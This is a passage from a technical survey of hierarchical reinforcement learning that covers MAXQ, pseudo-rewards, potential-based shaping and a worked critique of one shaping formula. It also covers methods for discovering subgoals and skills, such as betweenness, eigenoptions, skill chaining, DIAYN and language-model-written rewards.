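$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $i$ is the current subtask, and $a$ is the action or smaller subtask it chooses in state $s$. $V(a,s)$ is the task reward the agent expects while $a$ runs. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion function, is the task reward the agent expects from the end of $a$ until subtask $i$ ends. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pickup, for a reward of −2. The delivery takes seven moves and one put-down and earns 20, for a total reward of 12. Getting the passenger first is therefore worth −2 + 12 = 10.

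For these sums to be correct, the values must contain only task reward. If they included a subtask's pseudo-reward, the level above would count reward that the environment never gives. MAXQ therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. The sub-policy chooses its actions using the one that includes the pseudo-reward, and the parent subtask uses the one that excludes it.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

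A hierarchy usually rules out some behaviour, so it may not allow the best overall policy. Dietterich defines two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most task reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each sub-policy only has to maximise the sum of task reward and pseudo-reward on its own subtask, given the sub-policies below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may earn less task reward than the hierarchically optimal one.

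He illustrates the gap with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. The same gap appears in the following example. A robot starts in the left room, and the goal is in the right room. One sub-policy takes the robot out of the left room, and another takes it to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Sub-policy's return with no pseudo-reward | Sub-policy's return with ending values |
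|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | −5 | −5 − 2 = −7 |
| B | 3 | 8 | −3 | −3 − 8 = −11 |

With no pseudo-reward, the first sub-policy stops receiving penalties as soon as the robot leaves the room, so it takes door B, and the whole journey takes 11 steps. This is recursively optimal because door B is the quickest way out and the second sub-policy then takes the shortest path to the goal. The hierarchically optimal policy uses door A and needs only 7 steps. If the designer gives each door a pseudo-reward equal to the remaining penalties, −2 for door A and −8 for door B, the first sub-policy also takes door A.

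The same example shows why MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards out of the parent's values. The journey through door A takes 5 + 2 = 7 steps. A parent that included the pseudo-reward would count the last two steps twice and get 9. For door B it would get 19 instead of 11.

To fill in −2 and −8, the programmer has to know how far each door is from the goal, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts from guesses, solves the whole hierarchy, replaces the guesses with the values it computed, and repeats. Dean and Lin proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Dietterich suggests an alternative that needs less computation when there are only a few plausible pseudo-rewards: define a copy of the subtask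 for each and let the agent learn which copy to use. In the two-door room, one copy could favour door A and the other door B, and the parent would learn that the first leads to a shorter journey.

The weaker standard also makes sub-policies easier to reuse. A sub-policy that just leaves the room by the nearest door can be reused for any goal in the building, while ending values tie it to one goal. If the goal moves to a spot one step from door B and nine from door A, the robot still leaves through door A under the old values and takes 14 steps instead of the 4 it would need through door B.

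Subtasks that don't depend on their context can also ignore irrelevant facts. When the taxi is driving to a given place, it doesn't matter whether the passenger is inside. Without such simplifications, MAXQ must store 14,000 values for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. Dietterich found that MAXQ with these simplifications learned much faster than flat Q-learning.

Pseudo-rewards at the end of a subtask are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer treats either reaching the goal or leaving the right room as success for the second sub-policy. From most cells, a door is closer than the goal, so the second sub-policy sends the robot back into the left room. The first sub-policy then returns it to the right room, and the robot loops forever. Each sub-policy is optimal for its own subtask, even though the robot loses 1 of task reward at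 every step. Dietterich fixes this example by counting only the goal as success, but warns that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

### Reward-respecting subtasks

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) use an ending value that the agent can estimate as it learns. They focus on planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment to improve its value estimates without taking more actions. An option helps planning when its model predicts a better outcome from some state than any of the alternatives. The option should therefore collect a lot of task reward on the way and stop in a high-value state.

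They write the objective of an option that stops after $K$ steps as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{j-1}R_j + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)\right]$$

where $R_j$ is the task reward at step $j$ and $z(S_K)$ is the stopping value of the state where the option stops. A shortest-path subtask replaces the task reward with −1 per step and gives a stopping value of 0 at the subgoal.

To define the stopping value, they describe each state by a list of features $x_1(s), x_2(s), \dots$ and estimate its value as a weighted sum, $\hat v(s) = \sum_j w_j x_j(s)$. The stopping value for a subtask that aims at feature $i$ is

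$$z^i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

The bonus weight $\bar w^i$ is one of the highest values that the weight $w_i$ takes over time. Suppose feature $i$ is 1 in a hallway and 0 everywhere else, the hallway's estimated value is 0.4, and the bonus weight is 1. Stopping in the hallway is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, while stopping anywhere else is worth only that place's estimated value.

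Without the bonus, the stopping values would work much like −2 and −8 in the two-door room. Sutton and colleagues include the bonus because an option trained on the estimated values alone would approximate the policy for the whole task and probably add nothing new. The bonus prepares an option for times when its subgoal is worth more than it is now.

The stopping value also determines the termination function. The option stops wherever stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. In a room that contains both the hallway's entrance and the task's goal, the trained option heads for the hallway from cells near the entrance but goes to the goal from cells near the goal.

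### The two-room gridworld

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1. Each step in a region between the start and the hallway gives a reward of $-1$, and all other steps give 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The best route goes around the region and reaches the goal on the eighteenth step, for a return of $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.843. A reward-respecting option learns to take this detour to the hallway, while a shortest-path option goes straight through the penalty region.

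They gave the planner models of the four moves and one of these options, then measured how quickly its estimate for the start state approached the correct value. Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with the moves alone, and slower with the shortest-path option. All versions eventually found the best policy, since the planner could always use single moves instead.

Sutton and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown but do not separate their effects. To update a state, the planner looks ahead once for every available choice, so adding an option to four moves increases the work by 25%, from four look-aheads to five. The shortest-path option may also have been of little use, because a route through the penalty region is rarely part of a good plan. The reward-respecting option required the same extra work, but its benefit outweighed that work.

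The size of the bonus matters because it competes with the task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the option's stopping value by about 1%. For a bonus weight of 1, the reduction is about 0.01, much less than the penalty for a step in the region. For a weight of 100, the reduction is about 1, comparable to the penalty, and the trained option took the shortest path. A weight of 10 still gave fast planning. A weight of 0.1 made planning fastest at first but slower later.

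They then tried a larger grid with four rooms, a penalty region, and moves that went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, gave the fastest planning. Shortest-path options came second, so ignoring the task reward did less harm here than in the two-room grid. Planning was slower with eigenoptions, which come from the layout of the environment, and with options from option-critic, which learns options directly from the task reward.

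Planning with single moves alone started slowly but eventually gave slightly higher estimates than planning with any of the options. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final difference may not be significant. The graphs show the planner's estimates, not the reward an agent would collect, and some estimates exceeded the largest possible return.

Option-critic's options also learn from the task reward, but that was not enough by itself for it to perform well. Sutton and colleagues found that its value estimates were good only for states its own policies tended to visit, while the planner updated states all over the grid. It also had no separate stopping values for its options, and it rarely produced four distinct and useful options.

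These experiments measure only how much computation planning takes. In the two-room grid, the agent first took 50,000 random steps to learn its models, though about 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning. People chose the hallways as subgoals. The results support using the task reward when training options for planning, but they don't show whether the whole process, from choosing subgoals to acting well, is faster than flat learning.

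### Potential-based shaping

A worker that earns reward only on arrival may have to search for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This is known as reward shaping. The worker may learn to collect these extra rewards instead of reaching its subgoal. Suppose it earns 1 for every step that brings it closer to a door and nothing for stepping away. It can then step back and forth forever and earn 1 on every second step. Klassen (2016) describes a similar case in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal learned to ride in circles.

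The slides explain a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$ for every state and adds this reward to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is minus the distance to the door and there is no discounting, a step closer earns 1 and a step away costs 1. Stepping back and forth now earns nothing. More generally, the discounted total along a path of $T$ steps is

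$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does next. The final term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks towards zero as long as the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

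Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the problem, any added reward that does not come from a potential may change which policy is best. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy under the designer's original reward stays the best. If a worker's pseudo-reward already favours the wrong door, it will still favour that door after shaping. A misleading potential can also slow learning by drawing exploration to the wrong places, even though the best policy remains the same.

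The cancellation can fail when a sub-policy stops partway through the task, because the final term, $\gamma^K\Phi(s_K)$ after $K$ steps, depends on where it stops. In the two-door room, suppose the potential is −2 at door A and −8 at door B, and there is no other pseudo-reward. The first sub-policy's return becomes −7 through door A and −11 through door B, minus the same starting potential. Shaping therefore changes its choice from B to A. The leftover term acts as a MAXQ ending value, and it helps here because the potentials match the remaining distances.

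The same term can do harm if the potential is poorly chosen. Suppose a worker must stop after ten steps and its potential is minus the straight-line distance to a door. If a wall blocks the direct path, the worker may earn more by stopping in a corner next to the door than by getting halfway around the wall. The designer can restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at every stopping point. But the shaping total is then the same for every ten-step attempt, so when the worker cannot reach the door in time, shaping provides no lasting incentive to end in the better position.

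### When the subgoal changes

A potential can depend on the subgoal as well as the state. A robot in the kitchen may be close to completing "go to the kitchen" and far from completing "go to the garden". When the manager switches between these subgoals, the potential changes even if the robot stands still, and the shaping reward has to account for that change.

In August 2026, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, proposed a system in which a language model writes a list of subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. The score, multiplied by a constant, serves as the potential. They claim that this shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged however wrong the scores are. Their shaping reward is

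$$F = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},g_t)-\Phi(s_t,g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the subgoal at step $t$. Both terms use the old subgoal. If the subgoal then changes to $g_{t+1}$, the next step subtracts $\Phi(s_{t+1},g_{t+1})$, which does not cancel the potential that the agent has just received. Each change leaves behind

$$\gamma^{t+1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1},g_t)-\Phi(s_{t+1},g_{t+1})\right]$$

An agent that has just completed one subgoal and hasn't started the next typically has a high score for the old one and a low score for the new one. The difference between the two scores is then left over as a bonus for completing subgoals, whether or not they help with the task.

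An auxiliary reward can change the best policy even in a small task. An agent stands next to an open exit and earns a task reward of 1 for leaving. It can leave at once, or spend one step picking up a key it does not need and then leave. The first subgoal is to pick up the key, and the second is to leave. The potential is 1 when the agent holds the key and the subgoal is still to pick it up, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

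| Behaviour | Task return | Return with the published formula | Return with the new subgoal in the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up the key, then leave | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 |

With the published formula, the detour earns 0.9 in shaping reward for the key and another 0.9 for the exit one step later. The agent should therefore fetch the useless key, and the claim of policy invariance fails. The last column uses the corrected formula

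$$F = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},g_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t,g_t)$$

which treats the state and the subgoal together as a single, larger state. If the rule for changing subgoals is fixed and the potential is zero at the end of an episode, Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies again.

The condition about the end of an episode matters here too, because the final term need not vanish. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that it does, but one of their own numerical checks is a counterexample. They set the potential to 1 in every state of a three-state problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the best return fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Subtracting only the starting potential of 1 would have given −0.10. The remaining 0.81 is $0.9^2 \times 1$, the discounted potential left over when the episode ends after two steps.

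The best policy stayed the same in all four of their checks, including one with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task reward. But the checks used potentials for single states and did not include a change of subgoal, so they could not have revealed the problem with the formula.

Hounwanou and colleagues' experiment with a learning agent is also inconclusive, because they turned the shaping off. Scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. They compared a subgoal-following agent with PPO, a standard flat method, on a grid task where the agent must find a key and open a door. After 30,000 steps, PPO succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the subgoal-following agent in 9.3%, with three runs each and wide, overlapping margins of error. They estimate that PPO normally needs about 500,000 steps on this task. The subgoal-following agent never got past its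 first subgoal in any run, because the language model's wording did not match the phrases the program used to recognise success.

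## Finding subgoals without the task reward

Sutton and colleagues chose hallways as subgoals by looking at the maps of their grids. In a larger environment, the designer may not know which states would make useful subgoals, and the task reward may come too rarely to help find them. The designer can instead find subgoals using the layout of the environment, the range of things the agent can do, or what a language model has learned from text about similar problems.

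| Source | The subgoal | What earns pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck states | A state that many routes pass through | Arriving there |
| Spectral methods | A high point of a function computed from the map | Moving to a higher value of the function |
| Skill chaining | Any state from which the next option succeeds | Arriving in that set |
| Distinguishable skills | No fixed place | Visiting states that reveal which skill is running |
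| Language models | An outcome described in words | Reaching states that fit the description |

These methods aren't fully separate from the task reward. Some can't start until the agent has solved the task once, and one of the newest uses task return to choose between lists of subgoals. Searching for subgoals also takes computation and sometimes extra environment steps. Klissarov and colleagues point out in their survey that the hierarchy has to save more than this to be worthwhile.

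### Bottleneck states

An agent in one of two rooms has to use the door to reach anything in the other, so the door is a bottleneck. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, find bottlenecks by comparing the agent's successful and failed episodes and looking for states that are common only in the successful ones. If eight of ten successes pass through a door and only one of ten failures does, the door is a good candidate. The starting cell is not a good candidate because it appears in every episode.

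In *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, Şimşek and Barto (2008) object that this method cannot begin until the agent has solved the task at least once, and that it typically needs many more successes. The method also misses any door that is not on the way to the current goal, even though the next task may require it.

Their own measure needs no successful episodes. They draw the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each possible move, and ask how many shortest paths run through each node. For a state $v$, the measure is

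$$\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $w_{st}$ is a weight. With equal weights, this is betweenness, a standard measure of how central a node is. A state becomes a subgoal if its betweenness is higher than that of its immediate neighbours.

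Suppose two square rooms of nine cells each are joined by one door cell in the middle of the wall between them. The 18 room cells form 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms, so every path between them goes through the door. The other 72 pairs lie within a single room, and their shortest paths never use the door. If each pair counts once with a weight of 1, the door's betweenness is 81. An option that goes to the door therefore covers part of the shortest path for 53% of the pairs, whatever the task is.

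However, the two cells beside the door score slightly higher than the door itself. The eight other cells in the left room must pass through the cell just left of the door to reach the door or any of the nine cells beyond it, which gives 80 paths. Paths within the left room add 5, for a total of 85. The rule therefore selects the two cells beside the door and not the door. Şimşek and Barto found the same pattern in their own two-room grid. The difference matters little in practice, since an agent in either cell is one step from the door.

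Each environment had 100 test tasks, each with a randomly chosen goal. One agent had only single moves, a second also had options for reaching the betweenness subgoals, and a third instead had the same number of options for reaching randomly chosen states. The betweenness options improved learning greatly. Random options sometimes helped too, but much less, so the gain depended on which states the options reached. In a version of Dietterich's taxi problem, the subgoals included reaching the passenger and reaching the destination with the passenger on board, much like the subtasks that people write by hand.

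A single state is not always a sensible subgoal. In noughts and crosses, an agent usually can't force a particular board position, because the opponent also moves. Şimşek and Barto therefore defined one option with ten target positions, all of which let the agent set up a fork, a double threat that wins on the next turn.

The main weakness is that computing betweenness requires the whole graph. The number of operations grows with the number of states times the number of edges, so a grid of a million cells with four moves from each would take on the order of four trillion operations. Şimşek and Barto also propose a method that needs less computation, which builds many small graphs from short stretches of experience. It accepts a state as a subgoal once the state has appeared often enough and has been a local maximum of betweenness in a large enough share of the graphs.

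The edges of these graphs can also include the penalty for each move, which brings back part of the task reward. A strip of low-penalty floor through high-penalty floor then works like a doorway, even without walls. On a grid of this kind, two earlier bottleneck methods found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial, at random locations.

### Spectral methods

Options that lead to doors help an agent that knows where it wants to go, but they can make exploration worse before the agent has found any reward, when it may be choosing at random. Suppose it has four single moves and two options that run to a door. It will choose ten single moves in a row with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 2%. In any other sequence of ten choices, an option takes the agent back to a door before it has gone far, so it rarely reaches the corners of a room.

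In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) measured diffusion time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. In a four-room grid, adding only doorway options increased diffusion time. They proposed eigenoptions instead, which send the agent in many directions and over different distances.

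The method starts from the graph of states. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each state's number of neighbours. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every state, and those with the smallest eigenvalues change most gradually across the map. For a corridor of four cells, leaving out the eigenvector that is constant everywhere, they are:

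| Eigenvector | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothest | −0.65 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Next | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Least smooth | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

The pseudo-reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in the eigenvector's value:

$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

With the smoothest eigenvector, moving right from cell 1 earns 0.38, then 0.54, then 0.38. The option stops at cell 4, where no move earns a positive reward. Reversing the eigenvector's signs gives a second option, which runs to cell 1. The option from the next eigenvector runs to the nearer end of the corridor, or to the middle if the signs are reversed.

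Without discounting, these rewards sum to the last value minus the first, as in potential-based shaping. But here there is no other reward and the option can stop anywhere, so it learns to optimise only where it stops.

One eigenvector can produce options of different lengths, depending on the discount factor. For the least smooth eigenvector, moving right from cell 1 gives a reward of −0.92, and moving right again gives 1.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two steps are worth $-0.92 + 0.9 \times 1.30 = 0.25$, so the option goes on to cell 3. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth −0.27, so the option stops at once in cell 1.

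Machado and colleagues added eigenoptions in order of smoothness to agents in an open room, an I-shaped maze and the four-room grid. The first few increased diffusion time, but with enough options it fell well below the level for a random walk over single moves. In the four-room grid, the early options led to whole rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. The researchers then used Q-learning to train agents to get from one corner to the opposite one. During training, the agents chose at random among single moves and options. Performance was worse with a few options than with none, and best with 64.

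Machado and colleagues explain that options that are useful for planning may not be useful for exploring. A planner can ignore an option that doesn't help, but an agent that chooses at random will keep taking it, and one long option can undo dozens of single moves.

Unlike the reward-respecting options described earlier, eigenoptions ignore rewards along the way, so an option will pass through a penalty region if the smoothest direction leads there. The graph is unavailable in most environments, but Machado and colleagues show that an agent can get the same eigenvectors without it by recording the differences between successive observations and factorising the matrix of these differences, provided it has sampled every transition once.

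They applied an approximate version of this to the memory contents of Atari games, which gave 1,024 options per game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the score, close to the best methods of the time. They found it by examining all 1,024 options, and they chose its actions by looking one step ahead in the game's emulator. The result therefore shows that the set contained a useful option, but not that an agent would find it.

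Later work builds the options in rounds. The agent learns a representation from what it has seen, derives an option from it, uses the option to explore further, and then improves the representation. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) does this with neural networks in place of an explicit graph. It reports that these options cover the state space well and speed up learning of the task, even when the comparison includes the effort of discovering them.

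### Skill chaining

Skill chaining builds a single route backwards from the goal, rather than describing the whole state space as betweenness and eigenvectors do. *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) introduced it for problems in which an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a single state is a poor subgoal.

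The first option's subgoal is the task's goal. The second option's subgoal is any state from which the first option succeeds. The third option's subgoal is any state from which the second succeeds, and so on until one of these sets of starting states contains the agent's start state. Each option learns from the task reward plus a bonus for reaching its subgoal.

The agent learns the starting sets from its own attempts. Suppose a robot has an option for docking with its charger. It tries the option from ten places within two metres and docks nine times, then from ten places further away and docks once. It stores each starting state with the result and trains a classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict success from the state. The states whose predicted chance of success is above a threshold form the starting set, here a rough circle around the charger with gaps where furniture blocks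 the way. The next option only has to bring the robot into the circle.

Skill chaining gives each option a subgoal that the next option can start from, which a bottleneck does not guarantee. A robot might reach a doorway at a speed or angle from which its next option fails. Those states would count as failures, and the classifier would learn to exclude them from the subgoal.

The classifier is also the weak point. An untrained option fails from many states that it will later handle well. If the agent treats those failures as final, the starting set stays too small and the chain needs more options than necessary. If the set is too large, the agent starts options from states where they fail. Small errors also compound along the chain, so five options that each succeed 90% of the time complete the whole route only 59% of the time.

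Skill chaining cannot begin until the agent has reached the goal. Machado and colleagues class it, along with McGovern and Barto's method, among methods that start from observed rewards. They argue that when single moves are unlikely to lead to a reward, such methods are equally unlikely to discover any options.

### Distinguishable skills

An agent can also learn skills with no goal and no map. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, do this with DIAYN, which rewards a skill for being recognisable. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number $z$ at random and follows the policy for that skill until the end. A second network, the discriminator, sees each state and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that skill $z$ is running. The pseudo-reward is

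$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing skill $z$. With eight equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 1/8. If the discriminator can only guess, $q$ is also 1/8 and the reward is 0. If $q$ rises to 0.5, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. It can never exceed $\log 8$, or about 2.08, which the skill earns when the discriminator is certain.

Although $p(z)$ is fixed, Eysenbach and colleagues subtract its logarithm so that the agent is rewarded for staying alive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Without this term, the reward would be $\log q$, which is never positive. If the discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of 0.5, the agent would receive −0.69 at every step and would do best to end the episode as soon as possible, perhaps by falling over. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a designer can drop the term in tasks where ending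 quickly is desirable.

They also reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. To stay recognisable while acting randomly, a skill needs its own region, well away from the others. In a grid, the best set of skills divides the cells evenly and keeps the borders between regions short. The shortest borders are often doorways, so in two equal rooms joined by a door, two skills would take one room each.

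DIAYN learned to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a manager to choose a new skill every 10 steps when the cheetah had to jump hurdles, and every 100 steps when the ant had to visit five waypoints. The manager outperformed the flat methods they tested, including one with an exploration bonus. On the ant task, the agent did even better when the discriminator received only the position of the robot's centre of mass, so that the skills had to differ in where the robot went.

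That last result points to the main weakness, which is that skills can earn the full reward while differing only trivially. Suppose eight skills each hold one knee at a slightly different angle, and the robot never leaves its starting position. If the discriminator can tell the angles apart, all eight skills earn the maximum of 2.08 at every step, and learning to walk in eight directions would earn no more. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that skills can be distinguishable without being meaningfully diverse. Their reward for randomness pushes the skills apart, but it does not select for the differences that matter.

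DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), changed what the network has to predict. In place of a discriminator, it trains a model of the next state, $q(s' \mid s,z)$, and rewards a skill for transitions that the model expects under that skill but not under the others:

$$\log \frac{q(s' \mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s,z_i)}$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_L$ are skills drawn at random for comparison. If the model gives a transition a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and an average of 0.1 under the comparison skills, the reward is again $\log 8$. With this model, the agent can predict where each skill will take it and plan a sequence of skills for a new task without training a manager. But the formula still rewards differences between skills regardless of their size, so small but predictable movements can get a high reward.

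Later methods reward distance. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) represents each skill as a direction $z$ and learns a map $\phi$ from states to points. The pseudo-reward is the movement of the point in the skill's direction:

$$r = \left(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\right)^{\top} z, \qquad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert$$

Under the constraint, two points can be no further apart than the states they represent. If $z$ has length 1, the agent can earn at most 0.01 by bending a knee by 0.01, but up to 3 by moving its body by 3. As with eigenoptions, the rewards add up to a difference between the last state and the first, so the agent earns no net reward by rocking back and forth.

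Distance between raw observations can still be misleading. If the agent sees through a camera, switching on a lamp changes thousands of pixels and counts as a large movement. *METRA* (2023) instead measures distance in time steps, by requiring $\phi$ to place successive states no more than 1 apart. Switching on the lamp then earns at most 1, however many pixels change, and a skill earns a lot only by reaching states many steps away. Even so, a skill that takes a robot forty steps down a dead-end corridor can earn as much as one that takes it forty steps towards the exit.

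### MaestroMotif: rewards from a model's preferences

People can often describe a useful skill without being able to write a formula for it. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff et al., 2024) uses language models to turn such descriptions into pseudo-rewards for NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. The five skills described are exploring a level, finding a staircase down, finding a staircase up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to identify cursed items.

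For each skill, the language model Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of recorded game situations and picks the one that fits the description better. A separate network then learns a reward $r$ that reproduces these choices under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(s_1 \succ s_2) = \frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_1)} + e^{r(s_2)}}$$

If two situations have rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that the language model chooses the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes code that determines when each skill may start and stop, and which skill runs at a given time. The skills learn by reinforcement learning from the fitted rewards, with no reward from the game.

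For a new task, the larger model writes code to choose among the trained skills, without further training. The table compares MaestroMotif's success rates with those of two agents trained separately on each task. One of them, Motif, learns a single reward for the whole instruction from a language model's preferences, and the other learns from the task reward and the game score.

| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
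|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

On three longer tasks, MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of attempts. One task required finding the Gnomish Mines, eating there after getting hungry, and then reaching the Delphi. Neither Motif nor a language model that chose the game's actions directly ever completed any of the three tasks.

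People picked the five skills, and the skills suit the tests well. Some tests require reaching particular places, which depends heavily on finding staircases, and two of the skills do exactly that. Other tests count transactions in shops. The other agents received no such breakdown of the game into skills. The results are good evidence that a language model can write usable pseudo-rewards for subgoals that people have chosen, but they don't show that it can find the subgoals itself. Klissarov and colleagues also note that some tasks may not be solvable with any combination of the available skills.

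### Skill-latent rewards

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, also use a language model to propose subgoals. Their system, SKILL-LR, prompts the model for several lists of subgoals, trains an agent with each list, and keeps the list with the highest average return, so the final choice still depends on the task reward.

They tested it on small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and these became its three subgoals. At each step, a network that compares images with text decides which subgoal is active. A language model has already written a function that scores each action for that subgoal on several criteria. From these scores, another network keeps a running estimate $F$ of the return, and the agent's reward is the change in this estimate:

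$$\hat r_{t+1} = F(z_{t+1}) - F(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ now stands for the scores at step $t$. Here too, the rewards add up to the last value minus the first. They therefore favour the right behaviour only if the final estimate of the return is accurate.

In results averaged over four runs on an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid, SKILL-LR learned faster and more consistently than four alternatives, including PPO trained on the task reward alone and a version of SKILL-LR that scored every action against the whole task instead of the active subgoal. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison present most of these results as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They acknowledge that PPO eventually catches up and in some cases ends about 5% higher.

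SKILL-LR had a clearer lead on a harder task with two keys and two doors, but partly because other methods failed during training. Only SKILL-LR and PPO trained successfully in all three runs. Two of the other methods produced invalid numbers in two of the three runs, and another failed in every run. PPO is therefore the only sound comparison, and it also improved, but much more slowly than SKILL-LR.

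### How bad subgoals show up in training

A subgoal stated in words can fail because it is the wrong subgoal or because nothing connects the words to what the agent observes. Without that connection, the agent may never register a success, as happened in Hounwanou and colleagues' experiment. A designer can detect this by counting how often the agent completes each subgoal.

A partial connection is harder to notice, because the reward still varies. Klissarov and colleagues first showed the language model only the game's text messages, which had been enough for Motif's general-purpose reward. In early experiments, the messages didn't contain enough context to distinguish the five skills. The researchers then added the dungeon level and the player's experience level, and showed the model what had changed over the last 100 steps.

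The rule for recognising a subgoal can also be right at first and wrong later. To train their image network, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison labelled each DoorKey image using a rule that assigns "pick up the key" whenever the agent isn't holding the key. If the agent opens the door and then drops the key, the label returns to "pick up the key", although the agent only has to walk to the goal. A reward based on that label would encourage the agent to fetch a key it no longer needs. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report that the trained network correctly output "go to the goal" in this case, even though it had learned from the rule's labels.

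Sometimes the subgoal is sound but the worker can't reach the states where it applies. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each NetHack skill in separate episodes, most of the skills failed to maximise their own rewards. An agent that can't yet survive or find staircases will seldom meet a shopkeeper, so it gets little practice at trading. When all five skills ran in the same episodes, the simpler ones improved first and helped the agent reach places where it could learn the others. A flat pseudo-reward curve therefore doesn't prove that the skill's description is bad.

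A worker can master a subgoal that doesn't help with the task, so a rising learning curve on the subgoal doesn't prove that the subgoal is good. The choice of subgoals has to be tested against task return, as Shoaeinaeini and Harrison did when they compared lists of subgoals for DoorKey. One list added "navigate to the key" and "navigate to the door" to the three original subgoals. Both are correct steps towards the goal, yet the agent with five subgoals learned more slowly and earned a lower average return than the agent with three.

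## Learning subgoals and pseudo-rewards from the task reward

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison used task return to compare finished lists of subgoals. An agent can also use the task reward to change what its sub-policies pursue while they are still learning. Option-critic trains every option directly on the task reward. MODAC learns a pseudo-reward for each option and adjusts it according to how it affects task return. HAAR calculates the worker's pseudo-reward from the manager's advantage. These methods should keep sub-policies closer to the task than a hand-written reward would, but they need some task reward to learn from.

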